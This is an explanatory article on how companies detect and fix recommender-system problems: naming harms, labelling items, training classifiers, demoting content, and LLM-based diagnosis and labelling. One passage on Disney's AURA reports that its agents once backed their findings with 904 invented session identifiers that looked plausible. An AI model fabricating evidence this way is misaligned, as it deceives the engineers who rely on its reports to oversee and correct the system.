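# How deployed recommender systems are repaired: finding a problem, training a classifier for it, and changing the ranking

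## The three-step repair cycle and the systems it repairs

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts on a social network, videos or songs on a streaming service, articles on a news aggregator, or products in an online shop. Since a recommender determines much of what people see, a fault in it can affect millions of users at once. For example, a feed may fill with misleading headlines, or a music service may recommend the same few stars to most of its listeners.

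Companies tend to repair such faults in three steps. Staff identify and name a problem, build a procedure to detect the items concerned, and then change the recommender so that users see fewer of them. The same method can also increase the share of items a company wants to promote. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, described this pattern from cases at Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and other companies, and called it "values engineering". It can also be called the repair cycle, because companies usually repeat the steps.

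### How a recommender chooses what to show

Most large recommenders share a basic design, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) describes in simplified form. A moderation process first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough search narrows the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model then scores each candidate. A last pass compares the best ones with each other, for example to stop a single source from filling the screen.

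The recommender's first stage only has to find items that might suit the user. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes how the image-sharing site narrowed billions of saved images to about 1,000, mainly by looking for images that users had placed on the same boards. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), based on code that the social network released in 2025, reports that X gathers about 1,700 posts for its For You feed. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from accounts suggested by models of the user's interests.

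Ranking is the core of personalisation. In the documentation that X (2026) updated in May, a model estimates the probability of 15 different responses to each post. Eleven are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, sharing or pausing to read. The other four are marking the post as not interesting, blocking or muting its author, and reporting it. X then combines the estimates:

Score = Σ (weight of an action × probability of that action)

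A value formula combines several predictions about an item into one ranking score. X's formula gives positive weights to actions such as likes and reposts, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports.

The ranking depends on the weights as well as the predictions. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2023 blog post which reports that, according to X's documentation at that time, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose one invented post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, and another has a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27, the first post scores 0.235 and the second 0.31, so the second ranks higher. If the weight of a reply drops to 5, the scores become 0.125 and 0.09, so the first ranks higher even though the predictions haven't changed.

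In August 2026, X published the weights it uses. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported for the Russian trade press that copying a post's link now counts 40 times as much as liking it. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of the action, so a rare action has little influence unless its weight is large. Copied links therefore don't necessarily dominate the feed.

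Filters are rules that work alongside the formula, removing items from the pool before or after scoring. X removes duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts before scoring, and checks the selected posts for spam, violence and gore afterwards. Outsiders know much less about the filters than about the formula. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the August release left out the systems that use X's language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X says it withheld them because spammers and other bad actors could use the details to get around them.

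### Why engagement is only a proxy

Most of the predictions in a value formula concern engagement, which is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. Engagement data is easy to collect in large amounts because people produce it by using the product. In the 2023 synthesis, Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that people believe to correlate with value for the user, the platform or someone else. The strength of the correlation depends on the behaviour and the person.

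Dwell time, the time a user spends on an item after clicking it, is an imperfect measure of satisfaction. Older people may read more slowly, so a system that relies on dwell time would overestimate how much they liked an article. People also act out of habit or with incomplete information, so their actions don't always reflect their preferences. For example, someone who clicks on a headline has not yet read the article. Once a measure determines who gets an audience, publishers learn to raise the measure itself, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

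An item that suits its reader perfectly may still affect other people. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarised an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which switching on the For You algorithm appeared to move people's political opinions in a conservative direction. The shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. Clicks and likes do not measure such changes in opinion.

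Companies therefore also ask a small fraction of users survey questions, such as whether a post was worth their time, and pay raters to judge items. Survey answers and ratings are both scarce compared with clicks. Many companies supplement the survey answers by training a survey model, which predicts how a user would answer a question about an item they weren't asked about. These predictions are proxies too, and Stray and colleagues advise checking them continually against real answers.

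### Identification, operationalisation and adjustment

The 2021 paper divides the repair cycle into three phases. In the identification phase, designers learn of a bad outcome and attach a concept to it, such as clickbait.

Operationalisation turns the concept into a procedure for deciding which items count as examples of it. People can judge items by hand, but large platforms usually use a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that an item belongs to a category. The classifier learns from labels, which are judgements about individual items made by raters, users or other models. The company also has to choose a threshold, the probability above which the system acts.

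Precision and recall measure how well the classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, and recall is the share of all true cases that the classifier flags. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 headlines are clickbait, and that the classifier flags 80, of which 60 are clickbait. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A higher threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall.

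Neither number shows how much clickbait people actually see. For that, companies use prevalence, the share of views that go to items of a given category. The 100 clickbait headlines are 10% of the items, but if they attract 30% of the views, the prevalence is 30%. Adjustment, the last phase, aims to change this figure. Stray and colleagues found that companies commonly do so at three points:

- At training, engineers make the concept part of the ranking objective, the quantity that they train or tune the recommender to maximise. A model that learned to maximise clicks might now learn to maximise clicks while keeping clickbait low.
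- At launch, the company tracks prevalence as one of its main metrics and favours new features and models that improve it. The evidence normally comes from an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users the changed system and compares them with the rest. A team that is working on something else entirely may thus find its change held back because it spreads clickbait.
- At serving, the system acts directly on an item's classification. It can filter the item out, add it to the pool, or change its rank. Demotion means lowering an item's rank without removing it from the platform.

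An adjustment at serving can take effect as soon as the classifier works, and the company can undo it just as quickly. With an adjustment at training, the model itself learns the trade-off, but it is harder to explain why any single item was ranked where it was. The launch rule doesn't change the existing ranking and affects only later launch decisions.

Companies disclose little, so it is difficult to check how widely this description holds. The employer of two of the paper's five authors had kept their names off earlier versions. The authors conclude that the practice has worked for a variety of issues, but they call it reactive and would rather have users and other stakeholders directly help set a recommender's goals.

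### Clickbait, from clicks to classifiers

Clickbait was among the first problems to go through the whole cycle. Early recommenders often ranked items by the probability of a click, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) describes how this happened at Facebook. Publishers wrote headlines that urged people to click without telling them much about the article. These posts drew many clicks, so the News Feed showed them to more people and higher up. Yet when Facebook asked people what they preferred, 80% of the time they chose headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Facebook identified the problem by comparing what people clicked with what they said they wanted.

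Its first procedure for detecting clickbait used two signals that staff had designed by hand. One was dwell time. If people clicked a link and came straight back, the article had probably disappointed them. The other was the click-to-share ratio, which compared how many people clicked a link with how many went on to like it, comment on it or share it. Many clicks and little discussion suggested that the headline had led people to expect more than the article gave them.

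Research at Yahoo gave independent reason to think that dwell time would help. When researchers there tuned recommendations for dwell time instead of clicks, both dwell time and the click rate rose, as MarTech's *Yahoo Scientists* reported. The researchers thought that people may have liked the recommendations and returned for more. But dwell time is a crude signal because it also varies with an article's length and topic. In the same research, users spent longer on longer articles, up to about 1,000 words, and spent the most time on politics and science and the least on food and entertainment. A short recipe under an honest headline could easily score worse on dwell time than a long political article under a misleading one.

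Two years later the hand-made signals had helped, but Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) acknowledged in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that Pages (the public profiles of publishers and businesses) still relied on clickbait and that users still complained. Facebook turned to human labels. Staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information needed to understand the article and whether they exaggerated the article in a way that creates false expectations. A team reviewed thousands of headlines and checked each other's work.

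Facebook used these examples to build a system that identified phrases common in clickbait headlines but uncommon in others, much as an email spam filter does. Links from a Page or web domain that consistently posted clickbait then appeared lower in the feed. The demotion ended if the Page or domain stopped posting clickbait.

*New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) reports that Facebook could detect clickbait better by treating withholding and exaggeration as separate signals. In this next round, Facebook also increased the number of labelled headlines to hundreds of thousands, began demoting individual posts as well as Pages and domains, and started tests in more languages. A newspaper with no record of clickbait could now lose reach on a single article with a bad headline.

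Stray and colleagues judge that recommenders with trained classifiers do better than those that use only hand-made signals, because the classifiers draw on more human feedback and the model is more flexible than a fixed ratio or a cut-off in seconds. Facebook's 2016 detector was a fairly simple phrase matcher, which suggests that much of its benefit came from the labels. Labels are also more direct, because a rater judges the headline itself, whereas dwell time records a reaction that may have other causes, and only after people have clicked.

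There is little evidence of how large the improvement was. Facebook's announcements contain no figures for precision, recall or prevalence, and the 2021 paper has no measured comparison of the two methods. These sources do show that the company found its first approach insufficient and kept investing in the second. By the end of 2018, Facebook had extended the demotions to languages including Turkish, Hindi and Bengali.

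Clickbait remains a problem, and reducing it and sensational content was one of three stated aims when Google (2026) updated Discover, its personalised feed of articles, in February. Google also still uses the repair cycle on newer problems, such as "AI slop", low-quality material that spammers mass-produce with generative AI. Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* reports that, at an event in Zurich on 4 December 2026, Google described a "change flywheel" for Discover, in which it listens to user feedback, develops signals and then improves the product. Google said that complaints and negative reactions had "decreased substantially" after it brought in detection signals from its search engine, but gave no number.

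### The seven-step version

The 2023 synthesis describes what happens inside a company in more detail. Several of its authors worked at Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They follow a news recommender whose designers want users to meet a wider range of political views, and they take the change through seven steps:

1. The team researches unintended consequences. It studies earlier attempts and tests the idea on users, since some people may react to opposing views by rejecting them.
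2. It develops a metric. Raters judge whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and their answers train a model that makes the same judgement automatically.
3. It considers different product designs. Showing related articles below each item might serve as well as a new ranking.
4. It implements the change. Diversity belongs to a whole list and not to any one article, so the system must score lists, which takes more computation.
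5. It evaluates and advocates. The team tries the change on past data and then in A/B tests. If engagement falls, it has to persuade colleagues that the gain in diversity is worth the loss.
6. It sets up guardrails. A guardrail metric is a measure that a new change may not worsen beyond a set amount, so a later project cannot quietly cancel the repair.
7. It monitors the results. Staff look for bugs and shifts in user behaviour, collect fresh labels, and use surveys and interviews to find out whether people have in fact become more tolerant.

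Developing a metric corresponds to operationalisation, and choosing and implementing a design corresponds to adjustment. The longer version mostly adds caution before the change and upkeep after it. It also includes office politics: a working classifier can still fail to reach users because the change would worsen another team's metrics, whereas in the three-phase account a classifier leads more or less directly to a better ranking.

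Stray and colleagues call their process an idealised version of industry practice. They drew on public reports and their own experience as practitioners, because companies have published little about how they make such changes. A real team may skip steps or take them in another order.

The process also begins later than the 2021 cycle, after the company has chosen to promote diversity or to give it more weight than before. The paper offers no method for making that choice and lists it among the major open problems, so the seven steps contain no equivalent of the identification step.

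## How a problem is noticed and named

Staff may first learn of a problem from users, surveys, internal research, metric dashboards, journalists or outside researchers. Which problems they learn about depends a good deal on the sources they rely on.

### Reports and "not interested" clicks

A user who reports a post shows the company which item is at fault. But moderators check reports against the platform's rules, so reporting works best for content that breaks one. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram's well-being team, found that Instagram took down the content for only 2% of users who reported harmful posts, according to Michigan Public (2023). Moderators may have applied the rules correctly in the other cases, since a post can hurt someone without breaking any rule. But a company that counts only the reports it acts on will miss most of what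 its users complained about.

Instagram surveyed its users about bad experiences in 2021. The most common response to a bad experience was to block or mute the account, and the next was to close the app, according to company slides that the Molly Rose Foundation (2024), a British charity, later submitted to the regulator Ofcom. Moderators learn little about a post from either response.

Pressing a "not interested" button is easier than reporting a video, because people don't have to claim that the video breaks a rule. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok's button works, using automated accounts known as sock puppets. They trained accounts to favour one topic, copied the viewing history to fresh accounts, and then made the copies behave differently from one another. In a test with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for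 accounts that kept watching the videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested".

The button therefore had a strong effect, but people have to find it in the share menu or by holding a finger on the video. The effect could also wear off. In 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts stopped pressing the button and began watching the topic again. In five of those runs, they soon saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept pressing. The same happened in 11 runs among accounts that had only skipped videos. Real users also like, share and follow, and few are as persistent as a script, so their results may differ.

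EU regulators have doubts about the same button. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* reports their preliminary finding in November 2026 that TikTok's feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because it can draw people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, one of their concerns is that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express wish to see less of something. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control.

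Even when the button works well for the person who presses it, designers learn little from the click, because people press the same button whether they find a diet video boring or distressing.

### Surveys and internal research

A survey lets a company hear from people who never complain. Instagram already had one in 2021, but it covered only experiences that break the platform's rules. Staff also had reports, interviews, app store reviews and social media comments, but couldn't compare them directly. So they listed 22 problems and asked a random sample of users about them. Almost 240,000 people took part, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* by CCDH, a group that campaigns against online hate.

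Each person answered questions about five problems picked at random from a list of 22, and 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five in the past week. The figure was 57.3% among 16- and 17-year-olds and 31.2% among people aged 45 or over. The list included crashes and too many ads alongside bullying and unwanted sexual advances, so the 51.6% doesn't measure serious harm, though press reports described it as half of users having a "bad or harmful experience". It also excludes any problems people had but weren't asked about.

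Writing the questions for such a survey already involves naming the problem. Instagram asked people whether anyone had insulted, threatened or excluded them, damaged their reputation, or contacted them inappropriately. It avoided asking whether they had been victims of "bullying", which they might have understood in different ways. The ranking of problems also depends on how staff count them. Seeing too many political posts ranked twelfth by the share of people who had the problem, but seventh once staff took into account how often it happened.

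Follow-up questions helped to show which part of the product was involved. In 68.6% of cases, people who received unwanted sexual advances received them in private messages, so a change to the feed's ranking would do little about the messages themselves. (A recommender may still have introduced the two accounts to each other.)

Survey answers can train survey models, but they only record what people remember and felt. Meta, which owns Instagram, made this point when a figure on explicit images from the same survey came up in court. Its spokesperson said the figure came from users' accounts of their experiences and not from a review of posts, Shepparton News reported in February 2026. That is accurate, though a review of posts would not show how people felt about them. More fundamentally, people can only confirm problems that staff thought to list.

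Researchers inside a company can also compare people's survey answers with what their feeds showed them. Meta did this with 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. The researchers asked how often Instagram made the teenagers feel bad about their bodies, then manually reviewed a sample of the content they had seen over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of that content was what the researchers called "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for the rest.

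Meta needed that new name because its rules banned only content that openly promotes eating disorders. They allowed posts that judged people's body types or prominently showed certain body parts. The company's screening tools, which looked for rule violations, missed 98.5% of the content that Meta thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers weren't surprised, because work on an algorithm to detect such content had only recently begun.

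The study couldn't establish cause and effect, because teenagers who already felt bad may have sought out such posts. It also took a school year of surveys and a lot of manual work. A company may know about a problem for years without fixing it. For example, Instagram's researchers had warned in March 2020 that its algorithmic Explore page could send people deep into harmful content, according to a document published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021).

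### Journalists and outside researchers

Outsiders can look for harms that a company's own rules and metrics don't cover. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal found that Instagram was recommending paedophiles to each other, as Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled at a hearing (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Those recommendations might well have registered as successes in the engagement data, since the people concerned wanted to find each other.

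They can also study places that get little attention at headquarters. *AutoLike* (2025) cites work by Nigatu and colleagues, who used interviews and sock puppets to study YouTube in Ethiopia. They found that YouTube could recommend sexual content even to people who had searched for something harmless, such as a TV show.

Outsiders can't see a company's logs, so they have trouble measuring how common a problem is. For Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds The Reality of Teen Accounts*, young campaigners tested five new Instagram accounts with the default protections for teenagers. Instagram recommended sexual content to all five accounts, and content about body image and disordered eating to four. This is good evidence that the protections can fail, but five accounts are too few to measure how often they do.

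Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated sock-puppet studies from three years earlier and got significantly different results. Small changes to the simulated user, such as a slightly different topic of interest, could also change the results. A company can therefore learn of a problem from a single audit, but one audit is a poor way to track the problem over time.

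### What an average hides

Dashboards cover all users all the time, so staff can quickly spot a sudden change in anything they already measure. But the numbers can be hard to interpret. At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal contrasted Facebook's statement that bullying and harassment made up 0.08% of content with the survey finding that 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds on Instagram faced bullying every week. Both can be true, because the first is a share of content and the second is a share of people. If 0.08% of posts involve bullying, someone who sees 1,000 posts a week will see an average of 0.8 bullying posts. The survey may also have counted bullying in private messages.

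Averages can also hide the cause of a problem. *AURA* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a streaming service whose overall ranking score drops. An engineer can't tell from the score whether children's profiles are getting horror promotions, sports fans are getting reruns, or the same titles keep appearing all over the homepage. Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, who wrote the paper and built the system at Disney, describe this as a routine difficulty in their work.

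The overall score may rise even when the score for a small group falls sharply. Suppose children's profiles account for 2% of sessions and everyone starts with a score of 0.80. A new model raises the score to 0.81 for adults, but it shows horror promotions to children, whose score falls to 0.40. The average is now 0.98 × 0.81 + 0.02 × 0.40, or about 0.802, so the new model would look better in an A/B test that compared only the averages.

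Engineers can split the results by age, country or device, but somebody has to suspect the right group first. If the horror promotions reach only children in one region, splitting by age alone or region alone may not show much.

### Automated diagnosis at Disney

AURA is an attempt to find such failures without knowing in advance where they are. It uses agents, which are language models that can call software tools and work through several steps on their own. Kim and colleagues ran it on two streaming services, a family-oriented one that they call Platform A and a general one that they call Platform B. The process goes roughly as follows:

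1. A language model judges each session, the record of what the service showed someone and what that person did. It rates the session good or bad and gives a reason.
2. Agents sort the bad sessions into categories and merge those that overlap.
3. A stronger model studies a sample from each large or safety-critical category and suggests a cause. Another agent checks these findings against the sessions.
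4. Agents read the recommender's code and propose changes, which engineers receive as pull requests, the usual format for submitting code for approval.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged | 96,801 | 101,594 |
| Sessions rated bad | 18,901 (19.5%) | 4,154 (4.1%) |
| Estimated cost of judging | $321 | $250 |
| Cost of the later steps | $28 | $3 |
| Bad sessions in a reported category | 95.2% | 58.1% |

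The two platforms' rates are not directly comparable, because each platform's judge had its own instructions and calibration, and the team revised Platform B's instructions partway through. Platform B's lower rate may partly reflect a more lenient judge, so the nearly fivefold difference does not establish that Platform A is nearly five times worse. Judging a session cost about a third of a cent or less, so a company can examine far more sessions than its staff could read.

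On both platforms, the largest category was a mismatch with the user's preferred genres, at 48.3% of bad sessions on Platform A and 46.0% on Platform B. Age-inappropriate suggestions, the category closest to the horror example, made up 533 sessions on Platform A and 76 on Platform B. AURA rated their severity "medium" and "low" respectively, because its ratings depend on how many sessions a failure affects, not how much harm it does. Keeping only categories above 5% of bad sessions would have excluded age-inappropriate suggestions, so the team added other rules that could keep rare but serious failures in the results.

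The judge's reliability is still uncertain. Kim and colleagues had three other language models check about 200 of its verdicts per platform, and a majority agreed with 96.0% of them on Platform A and 87.6% on Platform B. Their answers were often uncertain, however, and one of the models came from a family that AURA also uses, which may have inflated the agreement. People have not yet properly audited the verdicts.

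Other recent work suggests that language models tend to judge recommendations too generously. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026), an untuned model predicted most of the titles that people went on to play, but also many that they didn't, because it didn't account for how rarely people accept a recommendation. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) instructs its judge to reject items by default to counter the same tendency. AURA flagged 250 sessions on Platform A in which the judge's verdict seemed wrong, but the judge had rated all of them bad, so this check wouldn't reveal failures that the judge had approved.

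A judge can also become less accurate as the catalogue and the audience change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes how Netflix continuously monitors a judge that assesses the short explanations shown with recommendations. Netflix retunes the judge when its behaviour drifts, but a person has to review the changes.

At Disney, engineers still make the important decisions. They can read the sessions behind a finding, override or dismiss it, or add it to their team's backlog. A named engineer is responsible for every change that goes live. Engineers have good reason to check the findings, because in an early run on Platform B the system supported its findings with 904 invented session identifiers, some next to real collection names that made them look plausible. Software now removes any identifier that doesn't appear in the original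 data.

Kim and colleagues plan to automate the next steps, which people do for now: training the changed recommender, evaluating it on past data and preparing it for an A/B test. The team has tested two of AURA's proposals for the genre problem on past data from Platform B, and neither improved the ranking for the 1,911 sessions concerned. AURA can identify a failure and suggest a plausible cause, but it hasn't yet led to a proven repair.

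### Biases that appear after launch

Practitioners who work on fairness also have to search for groups that a recommender serves badly. They may want to make recommendations equally good for different groups of users, for example, or to give little-known creators a chance of finding an audience. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who build recommenders at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The interviews took place in 2022, before tools like AURA existed.

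The interviewees wrote most of their fairness measures themselves. They started with metrics from earlier projects and their own hunches about what might be unfair, and in a typical project they wrote more than five new metrics. Published metrics often didn't suit them because many are designed for a handful of groups, while a recommender may have thousands, some with very little data. Half of the interviewees also had trouble reusing their own company's metrics because nobody had documented them properly. As a result, two teams at the same company may measure fairness differently.

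Teams found some biases only after launch, however carefully they had looked beforehand. A recommender changes what people see, and past data can't show how they will react to items they never saw. Their reactions then become training data, which can make a small difference grow. For example, if a model ranks a new singer slightly too low, the singer gets fewer plays, and the next model may rank the singer lower still as a result.

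How companies organised the work added to the delay. Legal teams gave clear instructions at the start of a project, but fairness specialists usually joined once the model was being tested on real users, and sometimes commented on outdated designs. All the interviewees spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, and they did not treat bias as an emergency the way they treated an outage.

Interviews with eleven volunteers can't show how common these difficulties are. People who agree to such an interview probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do, so the typical team may look for bias even less than theirs do.

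### Whose problems get noticed

Stray and colleagues (2021) object that only the problems most visible to a recommender's designers get fixed. This favours problems that affect the designers and their social circles, as well as the designers' own moral views. They add that each repair takes months or even years, so the method can't keep up with billions of people in millions of communities.

The interviews and Béjar's story support part of this. The practitioners interviewed began with hunches based on their own experience. Béjar returned to the company in 2019 partly because his daughter and her friends had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram, and their reports had led to nothing. He was an insider who learned of a real and widespread problem through his family. People in Ethiopia who got sexual videos after searching for a TV show were much less likely to have a relative at YouTube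 who could learn of their problem in the same way.

Random surveys weaken the objection because they reach people the designers will never meet. Automated diagnosis weakens it further, because an agent can read a session from a small market as easily as one from an engineer's neighbour, and no one has to complain first. On Platform A, AURA found 978 bad sessions in which the recommendations didn't suit the user's region, a problem that staff in San Francisco could easily overlook.

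But staff still decide what AURA looks for. They write the judge's criteria, and some of the searches that select sessions for study come from problems the team already knew about. After an initial period of open-ended discovery, they also limited the agents to a fixed list of 13 categories per platform, because the agents had produced more than 30 overlapping categories on Platform B when left to invent their own. As a result, an unfamiliar problem may be put in an existing category or in none. On Platform B, 1,739 of the 4,154 bad sessions fell outside the reported categories, either because their category was too small or because no clear fault was found in the sessions. A problem that affects only a small community could easily be among them.

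Session logs record what people clicked and watched, but not how they felt afterwards. Meta learned which teenagers felt worse about their bodies only by asking them. Most of AURA's categories describe recommendations that didn't match someone's tastes, so the judge could rate a feed that matched a teenager's interest in extreme dieting as good, unless someone had told it that such a match can be harmful.

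## Turning the problem into labels and a classifier

Once a company has named a problem, it needs a way to recognise that problem in millions of items. Meta's researchers found "eating disorder adjacent" posts by reviewing posts one at a time, which is only practical for a sample. To cover a whole platform, staff usually write a definition, have people or language models use it to label some items, and train a classifier on those labels.

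### Writing guidelines that raters can agree on

Most of the difficulty lies in the borderline cases. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, set out to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. They wanted to include attacks on immigrants but not criticism of immigration policy. In a first trial, raters answered a single question that covered all of this, and they barely agreed with each other. The researchers then split it into two questions:

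1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively, through hostility, stereotypes, talk of deportation, or blame for social or economic problems?

A comment counts as hostile only if the answer to both is yes.

The percentage of items on which raters agree is a poor measure of agreement when harmful items are rare. Suppose two raters each mark 10% of items as harmful at random. They will agree on 82% of the items by luck, almost always because both marked them harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

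κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. If the two raters agreed on 91% of the items, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

With the single question, agreement among the German raters was 0.175 on a version of kappa for groups. With two questions, it was between 0.43 and 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha. These measures are similar but not identical, so the size of the gain is approximate. The remaining disagreement was mostly about whether a comment was negative, and less about whether it concerned immigrants.

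Pinterest uses kappa to test its guidelines as well as its raters. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains that a low score prompts a review, because the policy may be ambiguous or the training may have failed. Raters can also score high while all misreading a rule in the same way, so Pinterest has specialists label a "golden set" of items and compares everyone else's answers with theirs. Raters who agree with each other but not with the golden set probably share a misunderstanding, which retraining can fix.

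Labels can be graded instead of yes or no. Pinterest's raters score search results on a five-point scale from "highly irrelevant" to "highly relevant", according to *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025). A scale preserves more information than a yes-or-no label, but it has more boundaries for raters to disagree about.

### Finding items to label

If 0.5% of items are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 50 harmful ones, too few to train most classifiers. Companies therefore search where harmful items are more likely to appear.

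Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, uses its users' reactions to find candidates for harmful videos. In *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), these were videos with more than 30 reports, videos that more than half of users disliked, and widely played videos with mostly negative comments. Experienced raters then decided which candidates broke the rules. The harmless examples came from videos that reviewers had already picked for their quality, that nobody had reported and that almost nobody disliked. Such extremes are useful for training, but they make a test too easy because most videos on a platform fall in between.

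A classifier's score can depend heavily on the items used to test it. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested publicly available hate speech detectors on 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022 and labeled by raters. It measured average precision, which combines a detector's precision at all levels of recall. The detectors averaged 87.2% on test sentences written by researchers and 40% on academic datasets, but only 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the drop occurs because only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful, and precision falls when there is less to find, but a platform's detector faces the same rarity. The detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and companies' private systems may do better.

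Suspicious items can be oversampled without distorting the estimate of how common violations are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from an existing classifier. The analysis then corrects for the risk score, so an item that the score made ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. Oversampling raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy, so the same labelling budget gives a more precise estimate.

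Active learning is a more elaborate approach that uses a partly trained classifier to select the items whose labels would improve it most, such as those it classifies with the least confidence. Hakimi and colleagues tried four versions, and none reliably beat random selection. They had already used a language model to remove comments that weren't about immigration, which may have left little for active learning to improve.

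### Who supplies the labels

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Cents to dollars per item | Any item, if raters know the language | Raters' own backgrounds and beliefs |
| User flags | Almost nothing | Only what users see and choose to report | Misses harms that people seek out or ignore |
| Expert fact-checkers | High, since each case needs research | A small number of claims | Which claims they choose to check |
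| Language models | A small fraction of paid raters' cost | Almost any item | The same mistake repeated on every similar item |

The cost of paid raters depends mostly on how long an item takes to judge. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8 cents for each German comment rated. Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos, paid professional reviewers $974 to judge 1,500 videos, or about 65 cents each (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025, *AI vs. Human Moderators*). The reviewers watched at most the first minute of each video.

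User flags are cheap and arrive continuously, but they are a poor guide to how common a problem is. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between user reports and the prevalence of violations. People may not report content they went looking for, and rare harms produce too few reports to track. Kuaishou avoids part of this problem by using flags only to find candidates, which raters then judge. Users' answers to surveys also serve as labels.

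False claims take more work to label, because a rater can't always tell whether a video is genuine by watching it, and someone may have to find a witness. In 2021, Stray and colleagues described how Facebook used both flags from users, who reported posts as false news, and professional fact-checkers, who investigated some of those posts. Trained models then applied the fact-checkers' judgements to near-copies of debunked items and to the accounts and websites that spread them. One fact-checker's label could cover many posts, but the models helped less with new claims that no one had checked.

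### Language models as raters

Pinterest has used language models to label its daily samples for over a year. Each model receives the image or video frames, the accompanying text and a written policy, and returns a label with a short reason. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single trained reviewer on two policies, using specialists' labels as the correct answers. Pinterest keeps the absolute figures confidential, so the table gives differences from the single reviewer in percentage points. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a rater or classifier flags.

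| Labeller | Recall, policy A | False-positive rate, policy A | Recall, policy B | False-positive rate, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three language models | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

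GPT-5.4 missed more violations than the reviewer but wrongly flagged fewer items, while Gemini did the opposite. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. The majority vote of three people had the best F1 on both policies, 3.4 and 2.7 points above the single reviewer. The majority vote of three models came within 1.8 and 0.6 points of the single reviewer. A company that replaces one reviewer with three models therefore loses little accuracy, but one that replaces three people with three models loses more.

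The gap was larger in an earlier Pinterest test on adult content, where Tian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall was 22.5 points higher than a single person's, but its false-positive rate was also 47.7 points higher. The tests used different models and prompts, and perhaps different policies, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

Labels from language models cost Pinterest about 95% less than human labels and arrive within a day instead of days or weeks. People still check a random subset of each day's sample. Pinterest uses these labels only to measure prevalence and never to act against a post or user, so a single wrong label does no direct harm.

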